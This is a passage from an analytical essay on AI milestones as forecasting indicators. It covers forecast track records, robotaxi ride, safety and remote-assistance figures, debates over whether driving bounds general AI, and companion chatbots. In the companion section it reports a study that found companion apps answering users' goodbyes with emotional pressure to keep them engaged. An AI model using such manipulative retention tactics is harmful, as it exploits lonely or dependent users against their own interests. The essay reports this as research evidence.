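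However, he does not apply it consistently. He also predicted that such services would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028, and in August 2026 he decided to count services with remote operators towards the 50, as long as the cars had no safety driver inside. He acknowledges that this makes his prediction easier to beat. The concession put the prediction at little risk, because Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and hoped to reach ten in 2026. If he made the same concession for the 2032 prediction, that prediction would change from correct so far to wrong by eight years.

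Brooks has a better reason for withholding credit. The original wording of his prediction required arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, and he says Waymo chooses where to collect him and rarely drops him right at his house. An outsider could check this condition by measuring how far passengers have to walk.

The dispute arises because one sentence contained two milestones. The first is a product, a taxi ride with no driver in the car, which San Francisco had by the end of 2024. The second is a capability, software that drives without human help, and it is more useful as evidence about AI. Whether it has been reached depends on how often remote staff step in, which Brooks notes the companies do not advertise.

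### Dates for AI milestones

The executives' promises about self-driving cars did not come true, even though many were for the near future. Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, is an extreme example. According to Brooks, Tesla began a robotaxi service in Austin in 2025 with 30 cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat. In October Musk said the Austin fleet would grow to 500 by the end of the year, but by November he was talking about doubling it to 60. He also wanted the service to reach Phoenix, San Francisco, Miami, Las Vegas, Dallas and Houston by the end of the year, but it was operating in none of them by then.

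Fye and colleagues found that short-range forecasts are more accurate, but Musk's was wrong with less than three months to go. He was also selling cars and the prospect of a robotaxi business. When a speaker benefits from naming an early date, the errors tend to go in one direction, so allowing a few years on either side of the date will not correct them. It is better to ignore the date and look at what the company has already done.

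Surveys of researchers avoid some of this pressure. In 2016 the research group AI Impacts and its academic partners asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do particular tasks. Their combined forecasts gave AI an even chance of writing a high-school essay by 2026 and of driving a truck by 2027. Chatbots were writing passable school essays by 2023, about three years earlier than forecast. The truck date has not yet passed.

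However, survey answers can depend heavily on the wording, so quoting a single forecast can mislead. When AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do any task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. It gave a 50% chance that every occupation could be automated by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart.

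More recent forecasts about AI tests have predicted results later than they arrived. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert on its panel was substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks.

### Real-world and artificial tasks

These examples fit a pattern that *Toward Better AI Milestones* pointed out in 2023, that driverless cars were taking longer than expected while AI kept beating expectations on artificial problems. If the pattern is reliable, forecasters should move their dates later for real-world tasks and earlier for tests and exercises.

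Much of the usual evidence for this pattern is weak because different kinds of people made the forecasts. The dates for driverless cars came largely from executives with a commercial interest in them, while those for benchmarks came from researchers and forecasting panels. The AI Impacts survey offers a fairer comparison, though of only one pair of tasks, because the same people forecast both essay writing and truck driving and gave them dates only a year apart. AI wrote the essay years ahead of schedule, and truck driving will be late if it does not arrive within the next year.

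Delays between a capability and a product, which benchmarks avoid, do not seem to be the only reason real-world milestones are late. Kott and Perconti counted a system as soon as it worked, whether or not anyone had adopted it. Forecasts about sensing, computing and communications still scored 87% on average, compared with 65% for weapons, vehicles and protection. A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0044 by their main test). So physical technology was harder to forecast even without adoption delays, and the forecasts that failed were mostly too early.

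The same study cannot show whether information technology arrived earlier than forecast, because it gave a system that arrived 15 years early the same score as one that arrived on time. The evidence for that half of the pattern comes from the benchmark finding, the school essay and Kay's remark about electronics.

There are exceptions on both sides. SpaceX's Falcon 9, a physical technology, had flown 46 times when Brooks made his predictions and 582 times eight years later, growth he says he did not foresee. Conversely, he had expected a conversational agent with long-term context to be on sale by 2025. In January 2026 he judged that he had been too optimistic, because language models still lacked the right kind of memory. Fye and colleagues even found that forecasts about autonomous and robotic technologies were more accurate than most.

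"Physical" describes the pattern better than "real-world". Keeping a firm's accounts is a real-world task, but it is done entirely on a computer, and none of these studies shows whether forecasts about it tend to be early or late. It would be reasonable to expect a household robot later than its promoters suggest, but the past record does not justify moving the date for an AI bookkeeper in either direction.

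### How wide a date range should be

The 30% rule gives a rough range around a forecast date. In Mullins's sample, 37% of long-term technology forecasts came true within 30% of their horizon from the forecast date. If errors follow a bell curve centred on that date, the range must extend about 42% of the horizon on either side to include half of the events, and about 80% to include 80% of them. A milestone forecast for ten years from now would then have a 50% range of roughly six to 14 years and an 80% range of two to 18 years.

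The bell curve is an assumption, and it probably understates how late a technology may arrive. Some of the failed forecasts were about events that never happened, which a symmetrical curve treats as merely late. A forecaster should therefore stretch the later end further, especially for physical products, and set aside some probability for never. Kott and Perconti mention a more encouraging result from TechCast, a long-running forecasting project, which reported average errors of about three years in one direction and one year in the other for forecasts ten years ahead. They add that this result apparently relied on experts' opinions about whether each technology had reached the predicted level of adoption.

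With ranges this wide, a milestone expected years before advanced AI could come after it. In the slow case of the bookkeeping example, the product reached the milestone in January 2030 and advanced AI arrived in March 2035, a lead of five years. If someone had forecast those two dates in December 2026, the 80% range would run from mid-2027 to mid-2032 for the milestone and from mid-2028 to late 2041 for advanced AI, an overlap of four years. If the errors in the two forecasts were independent, there would be more than a one in ten chance that advanced AI comes first. Shared causes would reduce that chance, because faster progress in AI would bring both dates forward.

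### Whether the record says anything about indicators

A milestone can arrive ten years later than predicted and still be an excellent indicator, provided that advanced AI is late too. Arriving on schedule doesn't make a milestone useful if it would have arrived then regardless of progress toward advanced AI. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) makes the related point that accuracy is desirable but not strictly necessary for a successful forecast.

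The hit rates in these studies measure how well forecasters predicted dates. To learn about indicators, a researcher would need to take an old list of predictions, record when each technology arrived, and check whether one arrival made another more likely to follow soon. Kahn and Wiener's list would suit this well because it covers many technologies over the same 33 years.

Kahn and Wiener's record does give a reason to distrust extreme probabilities, such as the 5% chance of a successful AI bookkeeper in a world without advanced AI. If Muehlhauser reads them correctly, they gave each innovation less than a 17% chance of failing to arrive, and about 55% never arrived. Careful people can therefore be very wrong about probabilities near 0% or 100%. Their mistake doesn't show that the 5% is too low, because they expected too much change and a person who says 5% may be expecting too little.

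The difference between fields is the closest thing in this record to a direct test of an indicator. Somebody in 1985 who saw that the computer predictions in *The Year 2000* were coming true might have concluded that the rest were on schedule, and would have been wrong about most of them. Kay suspects that people in general made this mistake, and that rapid progress in electronics led them to exaggerate how fast everything else was changing. Cheaper and faster chips drove one computing milestone after another, so each was a fair sign of the next, but they did very little to make human hibernation possible. A consumer milestone is likewise more informative about advanced AI if the same improvements drive both.

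## Driverless cars

People have cited driverless cars as a sign of advanced AI for many years, and the public records on them are unusually good. In California, robotaxi companies must report their rides, collisions and how often staff help a car. These records help test the claim that advanced AI can't be near while cars still need human help, and the opposing claim that driving is a poor guide because it is harder for AI than most office work.

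### The levels of automation

Both sides use a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. The scale classifies systems by who does the driving and does not measure how well they drive.

| Level | Who drives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The person; the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | The person, while the car controls either steering or speed | Adaptive cruise control |
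| 2 | The car steers and controls speed, but the person must watch the road throughout | Tesla's driver assistance in private cars |
| 3 | The car, in certain conditions; the person must take over when it asks | Some systems for motorway traffic jams |
| 4 | The car, within set limits; it can stop safely without anyone taking over | Waymo |
| 5 | The car, wherever and whenever a person could drive | None |

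A Level 4 system may be limited to certain areas, weather or types of road. Both a shuttle that circles a car park at walking pace and a taxi that covers much of Los Angeles can be Level 4, so the level alone shows little about ability. Level 5 is also a poor milestone, because it requires a car that can handle even a snowy farm track. A taxi company has little reason to build such a car, so the absence of Level 5 cars partly reflects what companies want to sell.

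A Level 4 or 5 car can still receive remote assistance, as long as the staff only advise it and the car does the driving.

### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, is well ahead of its American competitors. Its paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 a week earlier in 2026. That is about 2.2 million a month, which is hard to reconcile with the title of Herger (2026), *4 Million Trips Per Month?*. Sources count Waymo's locations differently. UA.News puts it in 15 markets. When Waymo opened in Tampa, San Diego and Denver at the start of September, Herger counted 13 metropolitan areas, while Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities. Waymo is also growing within its cities, and Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in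 5 cities*, describes an October expansion that took less than a week.

The figures from the California Public Utilities Commission are more detailed. Hubbard reports that Waymo provided 4.08 million rides in the state in the third quarter of 2026, 3% fewer than in the second quarter, even though September was a record month, 50% above September 2025. Its cars' mileage rose 18% to 33.3 million miles. Most of the extra miles were driven without passengers, which raised the share of such miles from 41.1% to 47.9%. A milestone based on miles would have shown rapid growth in a quarter when customers took fewer rides.

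Waymo has had the most trouble on freeways. It stopped its freeway rides in May and resumed them at the end of July, just over three months before California's ban. Kelety reports that the ban covers driverless testing as well as paid rides, though Waymo still tests on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel. The incidents that led to the ban resembled those in May, so whatever Waymo changed in between did not solve the problem.

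Amazon's Zoox builds its own vehicles, which have no steering wheel or pedals. It has carried more than a million riders in San Francisco and Las Vegas (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County*). In Santa Monica, which it entered in November, only employees and their friends and families can ride so far. Many of its past rides would not count towards a milestone that requires paying passengers, because Zoox could not charge for them until it received a federal exemption in July (Popa, 2026, *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides*). The exemption is limited to 2,500 vehicles a year.

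Tesla's robotaxi mileage is growing quickly from a low base. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that the company's robotaxis had driven 380,000 miles without supervision by late July and more than a million by 3 September. Waymo's fleet drives a million miles in about two days. In December Tesla announced a total of ten million autonomous miles, but *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) notes that the company did not make clear whether this includes supervised driving.

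In November the Texas register listed 1,507 Tesla vehicles and 1,321 from Waymo, but a registered car may not be carrying anyone (Teslarati, *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever*, 2026). According to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026), Tesla's service runs around the clock in eight cities in Texas and Florida. Humans still supervise Tesla's service in the San Francisco Bay Area, so it isn't a robotaxi service as defined here.

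China's largest operator, Baidu's Apollo Go, may be closer to Waymo in size. It drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres (21 million miles) in the third quarter, according to 杨's *百度Q3财报* (2026). Its "footprint" of 30 cities includes places such as London, where it is only testing. Pony AI had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September, and Asianet Newsable's *Why Is PONY Stock Rising In Pre-Market?* (2026) gives its year-end target as 3,500 in 20 cities. Pony AI and WeRide, another Chinese operator, are still losing money, according to Eastmoney's *Robotaxi双子星三季报* (2026).

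### Remote assistance and the San Francisco power cut

Waymo's cars drive themselves but can request help from staff. If the software can't determine whether a lane is closed, for example, the car can send its camera images to a staff member, who answers a question or suggests a path. The software then determines how the car proceeds. This differs from remote driving, in which a person steers from a desk.

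In the third quarter, remote staff helped Waymo's cars in California at 161,824 stops, or about once every 205 miles. At that rate, a person who drives 13,000 miles a year, roughly the American average, would phone for help more than once a week.

Hubbard puts the rate at about four stops per 100 rides, but some of those stops happened while the car was empty. The average ride with a passenger was 4.25 miles. If stops are equally likely on every mile, only about 2% of rides include one. The milestone for Los Angeles proposed earlier would allow human help on at most 1% of rides, so Waymo would have to roughly halve its current rate. (It might have to do more if staff also advise cars that don't stop.)

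The ordinary workload is small. The 161,824 stops average about 73 an hour across California. If each takes two minutes, three people working at once could handle them if the requests arrived evenly, but they don't always. On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo cars stopped in the road, some at junctions, and blocked traffic. The company suspended its service that evening.

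Waymo explained afterwards that its cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from staff before crossing. So many requests arrived at about the same time that staff could not keep up, and the cars waited.

Waymo's explanation suggests that the episode was a smaller failure than critics claimed. They took it as proof that the cars can't handle the unexpected. The company says it introduced the confirmation step as a precaution when its fleet was small, and had not revised it as the fleet grew. If that is right, the cars had most of the ability they needed, but the company did not yet trust them to act without confirmation. This weakness would not have shown up in the average rate at which cars need help, because a fleet that needs little help on a normal day can need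 a lot when the same problem affects every car at once.

### How safe the cars are

The most recent safety figures come from Waymo and cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the whole distance, Waymo's cars had about 180 of these crashes, while human drivers would have had more than 1,000. Waymo's cars also had 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

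These are the company's own figures, but an earlier version passed peer review. Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, published it in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. They compared Waymo's crash rates over 56.7 million miles with human crash rates from police reports in the same counties, counting only passenger vehicles on surface streets. Waymo's crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% less frequent, and its injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent. The comparison excludes freeways, from which California has now banned Waymo.

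Insurers in China, who lose money if they underestimate the risk, seem to have reached a similar view. Pony AI's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) states that insuring one of its newest robotaxis costs about 40% as much as insuring a taxi with a driver, down from about 50% in 2025.

Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to support strong conclusions about deaths alone. Americans have a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to cause only about three deaths over the same distance.

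Even a very good safety record is limited evidence about general intelligence. The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A car that always pays attention will avoid their crashes without understanding more than they do. Situations that require human judgement may be so rare that a car can fail at all of them and still have fewer accidents than people. For instance, it could stop whenever it cannot work out what to do, which is usually safe but can leave it blocking a junction.

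### The case that slow progress counts against advanced AI

Rodney Brooks's *AGI Has Been Delayed* (May 2019) argues that an AI with human-level capabilities should be able to drive a car as well as a person can. A car can drive itself without human-level intelligence, so Brooks treats driving as a lower bound on AGI, and he believes it is "a very low bound". At the time, every driverless trial on public roads still had a safety driver or steward on board. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, expected driverless cars to join ordinary traffic gradually over 30 to 50 years. If he is right, Brooks's argument implies that AGI will take at least that long.

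In the comments, Brooks corrects readers who thought he blamed the delay in driverless cars on a lack of AGI. He also sets aside the suggestion that cities could adapt their roads for the cars, since that would not change how long it takes to build a car that doesn't need adapted roads. His argument assumes only that AGI could do everything a driver can.

One problem is that Urmson's estimate seems to describe how long driverless cars will take to spread, and the time people take to replace their cars does not limit how soon AI can learn to drive. A commenter quoted an interview in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years, followed by a phase-in over the next 30 to 50 years. Brooks replied that Urmson was clearly talking about Level 5, but the quotation supports the commenter.

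The other problem is that a forecast for driving has to allow for AGI coming first. Suppose ordinary engineering would take 40 years to produce a Level 5 car, but AGI arrives in 15. The AGI could help engineers finish the driving software, so Level 5 might arrive in year 15 or soon after. Driving would still be one of the things AGI can do, as Brooks says, but slow progress on driving would not have delayed AGI. You can only use the 40 years as a lower bound on the time until AGI if you already assume that AGI won't arrive before then.

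Yarrow Bouchard put the argument in a better form in 2023, asking how likely it is that a world that achieves AGI by 2030 or 2035 would not have solved Level 5 driving by 2023. Bouchard expected the odds to be low, because driving seems narrow enough that AI should master it fairly early in the progression from playing video games to doing nearly everything.

This is the top half of a likelihood ratio:

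P(no Level 5 by 2023 | AGI by 2035) / P(no Level 5 by 2023 | no AGI by 2035)

The denominator is close to 1, since few people would expect Level 5 by 2023 if AGI were far away. The table uses 0.98 for it and a starting forecast of 30%.

| Probability of no Level 5 by 2023, if AGI arrives by 2035 | Likelihood ratio | Forecast of AGI by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 18% |
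| 0.2 | 0.20 | 8% |

If Bouchard is right that driving is one of the early achievements, 0.2 might be reasonable, and the absence of driverless cars would be strong evidence against AGI by 2035. But someone replied that 2035 was still 12 years away. In 2011, 12 years before that discussion, neural networks were a minor branch of AI, and recognising what was in a photograph was very hard. If that much can change in 12 years, AGI by 2035 does not require driving to be solved by 2023, and 0.9 is the better figure.

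The same question is harder to dismiss for a nearer deadline. As of December 2026, there is still no Level 5 car, and a forecast of AGI by 2030 has only four years left to come true. If Bouchard is right about driving, Level 5 cars should already exist in most scenarios where AGI arrives by 2030. The disagreement therefore depends mainly on whether driving is easier for AI than the other things AGI must do.

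### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, argued in 2023 that it was unclear whether AGI or robotaxis would come first. By AGI he meant a program that could replace any remote worker and outperform the best people at every important task. This is close to the definition of advanced AI used here, but more demanding. He gave two main reasons to doubt that driving is the easier problem.

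The first is the size of the computer. Much of the recent progress in AI has come from larger models, and a developer running one in a data centre can buy more chips. A car has to carry its computer, because waiting for a distant server would delay braking. Kokotajlo estimated that a network ten times larger would add tens of thousands of dollars to the price of a Tesla and reduce its range by 6%. He thought a network a hundred times larger would be infeasible for at least a decade. He compared the existing network to an ant's brain and thought it might be nearly impossible for a network of that size to drive as well as a person.

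The second is that a driving error may kill someone, whereas a chatbot can fix an error it makes in a program. Companies therefore cannot let their cars learn by crashing, and the public and regulators tolerate very few failures. He thought robotaxis would probably have existed already if cars bounced off each other harmlessly.

Kokotajlo also considered the best argument against his view, which is that remote workers use many skills and drivers only a few, so at least one of the remote workers' skills is probably harder than driving. He answered that AI need not learn all those skills directly. It may first automate AI research, and no task in that research seemed to him harder than driving safely. Researchers could then use the faster progress to build AGI, robotaxis or both, and they might well choose AGI because it is worth more and faces fewer rules.

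Bouchard objected to both reasons, arguing first that the cost of running a model should limit chatbots too, since a subscription has to pay for the computing it uses. Kokotajlo replied that people were already paying for GPT-4, which was far too large to run in a Tesla. Bouchard also noted that Tesla's customers supervise its software on real roads, so the company can collect examples of its mistakes. Kokotajlo partly agreed, but said that customers often intervene because they are nervous, so an intervention is weak evidence that the car was about to crash, and that there were very few recorded crashes to learn from. He considered the size of the computer his strongest argument.

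### What happened to each side's predictions

Kokotajlo soon came to think that robotaxis were closer than he had assumed. A participant in the discussion had plotted the total distance driven by cars from Cruise, a company that General Motors owned, and found that it was growing roughly tenfold each year. If the trend continued, Cruise would have driven nearly a trillion miles by the end of 2027, about a third of what all American drivers cover in a year. The participant called the projection "wildly speculative" and expected growth to slow at some point. Kokotajlo worked out that robotaxis might reach a million rides a day in 2025.

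In October 2023 another driver's car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended the company's permits, and Cruise halted its driverless service everywhere. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The projected trillion miles implied about 30 billion by mid-2026. Waymo, the American leader, had driven less than 1% of that. The projection failed partly because a tenfold increase is easy when a fleet grows from a few cars to a few hundred, and much harder after that. The trend also could not reflect the chance that one crash would end the service.

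The New York Times reported after the accident that Cruise had 1.5 operations staff per vehicle, and that they intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, replied that this was how often the cars requested help, not how often they received it. Even so, the mileage curve had not shown how much the cars depended on people. Waymo's rate of one stop every 205 miles is measured differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest a real difference.

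Cruise's closure supports Kokotajlo's argument about the consequences of mistakes, since a chatbot company would be unlikely to close because of one bad answer. California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving also supports it, since the state imposed the ban even though, according to Waymo, the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

His argument about computers has held up less well. Waymo's cars run on onboard computers and have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. They also use laser sensors, detailed maps and remote staff, so they don't quite prove that a small network can drive like a person. But they show that a company can run a useful and safe service without waiting for cars to carry much larger models.

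Brooks was right to doubt that driverless cars would arrive soon, but his claim that driving is a very low bound looks weaker than it did in 2019. AI now writes software and does research mathematics, while no car can drive itself everywhere. If driving were much easier than most human intellectual work, AI should have mastered it first. This is Moravec's paradox, the observation that the tasks people do without effort are often the hardest for machines. The absence of Level 5 cars is therefore weaker evidence against advanced AI, at least for AI that does computer work.

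Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's driving software team until 2022, draws a different lesson from self-driving, which he has used as a case study in how automation happens. A friend at Waymo gave him a faultless ride around Palo Alto in about 2014, but roughly a decade passed before people in San Francisco could pay for one. He describes the work in between as a "march of nines", in which going from 90% reliability to 99%, or from 99% to 99.9%, takes about as much effort as reaching 90% did. He thinks important software has the same problem, since one mistake can expose the private data of millions of people.

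If Karpathy is right, Kokotajlo overestimated how well office work tolerates mistakes. A person can check an AI's draft email before sending it, but no one would catch the mistakes of an AI bookkeeper that works alone for a year. Driving would then be a fairly good guide to how long it will take before AI can do such work unsupervised, even though the skills are different.

### A million rides a day

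Kokotajlo's threshold for robotaxis was at least a million fairly normal taxi rides a day. Waymo provides 500,000 paid rides a week, or about 71,000 a day, so it would have to grow 14-fold to reach the threshold on its own. Its paid rides increased tenfold in roughly two years after May 2024, and at that rate it would need a little over two more years. In California, where Waymo is most established, its rides in September were up 50% from a year earlier, and at that rate it would need six and a half years. Neither estimate deserves much confidence, because a robotaxi company's growth can stop abruptly, as Cruise's did.

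Other companies' rides would count too, although Tesla and Baidu don't give comparable totals. If Baidu's Apollo Go provided as many rides per mile as Waymo does in California, it would have averaged about 28,000 rides a day in the third quarter. This is a rough guess, because Apollo Go's mileage may include test drives, but adding Waymo's rides brings the total to about 100,000 a day, a tenth of the threshold.

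Kokotajlo added the condition that no human be watching and ready to take over. A service with an employee in every front seat clearly fails. Waymo probably passes, because its remote staff answer questions and do not watch each car continuously in case they have to drive. But Kokotajlo seems to have wanted more than that, because he concluded that Cruise's service was "not robotaxi material" when he read that it had 1.5 workers per car. A threshold that also specified a minimum number of miles between requests for help would match his intention better.

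He chose the number because a million rides a day would mean that robotaxis were a profitable, ordinary business with no hidden problem. That makes it a good milestone for the taxi industry but a weaker one for forecasting AI, like other milestones based only on volume.

### Whether driving and general AI now share a cause

Driving would be a better indicator if its progress came from the same source as progress in general AI, but in 2019 the two had little in common. Engineers built separate parts for recognising objects, predicting their movement and planning a route, and little of this work helped with building chatbots. Since then, developers have begun to build driving systems from *multimodal models*, which are trained on several kinds of data, such as images and text.

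An early example is EMMA, which Hwang and colleagues at Waymo described in a late 2024 paper. They adapted Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, to take in camera images and written instructions such as "turn left" and write out the car's next positions as text. It planned routes well on standard tests, but it could process only a few images at a time and did not use laser or radar data. It also needed too much computing to be practical in a car, a problem Kokotajlo had predicted.

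Developers have found ways round the limits of a car's onboard computer. In December 2025 Waymo described how it trains large models in data centres, one of them with the help of Gemini, and then uses them to teach smaller models that run in the car. The smaller models only have to contain what they need for driving. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), Wang and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia instead started from a general model that reasons about images and trained it to explain what is happening on the road before it chooses a path. In difficult cases this improved its planning by up to 12% over a version that only predicted the path. The model took 99 milliseconds to respond in a test car.

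Driving models may also improve with scale, as language models do. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh et al., 2025), a Waymo study, tested this using 500,000 hours of recorded driving. As the researchers used more computing for training, the model's errors fell along a smooth, predictable curve, similar to the one for language. A small model could also match a larger one, up to a point, by generating many possible futures and grouping them, which gives engineers another way to cope with a small computer.

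The training methods for driverless cars and language models are converging too. Pony AI says it first trains its software on human driving and then improves it by reinforcement learning, in which the software practises in simulation and learns from the results. Language model developers follow much the same two steps. Pony AI claims that only the second step can take its cars beyond what human drivers have shown them and enable them to handle rare situations. The company was describing its product to investors, and it gives no test results to support the claim.

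So there is now a shared cause, but it is hard to tell how much of a robotaxi's performance it explains. The published systems are mostly research models, tested on recordings, in simulators or on short drives, and companies do not disclose exactly what runs in their taxis. If improvements in general models quickly improved driving, Waymo's cars should need less help after each one. The cars stopped for help 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters of 2026. That is no sign of a rapid effect, though two quarters are too few to be sure, especially since the service area was changing.

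Progress in general AI can also improve driving, but better driving does little to help AI with other tasks, such as writing software. A taxi company also needs time to adapt, shrink and test a new general model before using it to carry passengers. Robotaxis are therefore more likely to lag behind advances in general AI than to precede them. A sudden improvement in driving could confirm that general models had become more reliable, but a forecaster could probably have seen the change earlier by testing the models directly.

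### Which measure to watch

The number of new cities is the least informative of the likely measures, though it gets the most attention. A company needs permits, depots and cars to open in a city, and it can often prepare the streets in advance. El Español expects Waymo's international expansion to begin with people driving the cars to map the streets. The time this preparation takes would be a more useful measure. If the time from the first mapping drive to the first driverless ride fell from a year to a week, the software would have to be adapting with much less human work.

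Miles per human intervention is a better measure, and California already publishes the figures needed to calculate it. Like the Los Angeles milestone, it has to be measured on the same streets each time. It also needs a fixed definition of intervention, or a company could improve its figure by removing a confirmation step like the one that caused trouble in the power cut. The worst day of each quarter should be reported separately, since an average can hide a failure that affects the whole fleet.

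Driving in unmapped places would be the most informative milestone for judging progress in AI. A car on an unfamiliar street must work out the lanes, signs and local driving habits for itself, as Level 5 requires and as people do when they drive a hired car abroad. If the test forbids maps and advance visits, money and careful preparation can't easily substitute for that ability.

The probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose the chance that Waymo serves 30 cities within three years is 0.9 if advanced AI is within ten years and 0.8 if it is not, which gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. Now suppose the milestone is a robotaxi that averages 10,000 miles between requests for help in counties its company has never mapped. If the corresponding chances are 0.5 and 0.15, the ratio is 3.3, enough to raise a 30% forecast of advanced AI within ten years to about 59%. This evidence would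 be weaker if the company had spent years writing special rules for unusual roads, and stronger if the cars had started needing much less help when the company simply replaced its model with a newer general one.

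## Companion systems and conversation that passes for human

A companion system is a conversational AI product that people use for company, friendship or romance. Like other chatbots, companions can reach customers soon after the technology is ready, which should make them better indicators than robotaxis. But their success may not depend on the technology, because people have grown attached to programs with almost no ability.

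### What a companion system consists of

Suppose a user types "I saw my sister again today" to a companion called Mia. The software searches its notes from earlier conversations and finds one about the user's quarrel with the sister in March. It then builds a prompt from a description of Mia's character, that note, the most recent messages and the new one. A language model generates a reply from this prompt, perhaps a question about whether the two have made up, and a speech model may convert the reply to audio. Afterwards the software saves anything from the exchange that could be useful later.

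The language model itself usually learns nothing from all this. Mia's memory is text that other software stores and shows to the model again.

| Part | What it does | What improves it |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Writes the replies | General AI progress |
| Persona | Gives the character a name, a history and a manner | Mostly product design, since it can be a page of written instructions, though better models stay in character longer |
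| Stored memories | Bring earlier conversations into the prompt | Both: engineers design the storage, and the model has to make sensible use of what it finds |
| Voice | Speaks and listens | Progress in speech models, which also make cloned voices possible |
| Design for engagement | Keeps people talking, through reminders, rewards or training on the replies that users like best | Mostly product design |

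Design for engagement can increase use without any improvement in AI. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School found that popular companion apps answered more than a third of users' goodbyes with emotional pressure, for example by suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. A chatbot from the 1960s could have produced the same line from a script. In experiments, such pressure increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times.

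### Attachment to simple programs

ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published in 1966, did inspire attachment. It looked for keywords in what the user typed, then answered with a stock phrase or turned the user's words into a question, as a psychotherapist might. A user who mentioned their mother might get a prompt to say more about their family. Weizenbaum later wrote that his secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

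The companion app Replika launched in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, and had millions of users by 2020. In February 2023 its maker blocked erotic role-play, and many users said they were grieving for a partner whose personality had vanished overnight.

This history makes the popularity of companions weak evidence that advanced AI is near. Suppose the probability that companions become popular is 0.95 if advanced AI is within ten years and 0.9 if it is not. Both figures are invented, but ELIZA and Replika are good reasons to make the second one high. The likelihood ratio is then 1.06, which raises a 30% forecast to 31%.

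Controlled studies also suggest that attachment depends on more than a model's capability. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to different kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, whichever version they had. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. But they all had the same underlying model, so differences in model capability cannot explain why some became more dependent than others.

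De Freitas and another group of colleagues found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person. The chatbot's performance made some difference, but feeling heard made more. Neither study establishes how much attachment depends on the model's capability. A direct test would randomly assign people to the same persona on a weak or a strong model and compare their attachment after a few months.

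### How many people use companions

Estimates of how many people use AI companions depend heavily on the survey question. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, reported in 2025 that 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. Pew Research Center asked about particular uses of chatbots, and reported in early 2026 that 16% of American teenagers had used one for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

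Companionship is a small part of what people do with general chatbots. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic economists, classified 1.9% of messages as about relationships and personal reflection. ChatGPT was handling about 2.5 billion messages a day by July of that year, so 1.9% would be nearly 50 million a day.

A Chinese research centre surveyed more than 8,500 minors in 2025. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that over 60% had used AI, and that more than 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI and not with real people.

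China has since shown how a government can change such figures without any change in AI. On 15 July 2026 it began to regulate services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuous emotional interaction. According to *China’s First Regulatory Framework for Virtual Companions Soon to Take Effect*, a summary by the law firm Hunton, the rules do not cover customer service, work assistants or education unless they involve this kind of interaction. Providers must submit a safety assessment when they launch a companion service and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Xinhua reports that companions must also remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

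Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, three of China's major AI apps, responded by suspending the features that let users design a character and talk to it as a friend or lover. The apps still offer ordinary conversation, including emotional support. Global Times' *New regulations reshaping how people interact with AI companions* describes a 16-year-old who stopped using Doubao after the change, and a 20-year-old student who still talks to her companion on another app, where pop-ups now show how long she has been chatting. The newspaper is state-run, and two users are too few to show a trend. Still, the boy stopped because a feature was removed, and there is no sign that the underlying model got worse.

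### Turing's proposal and the early stunts

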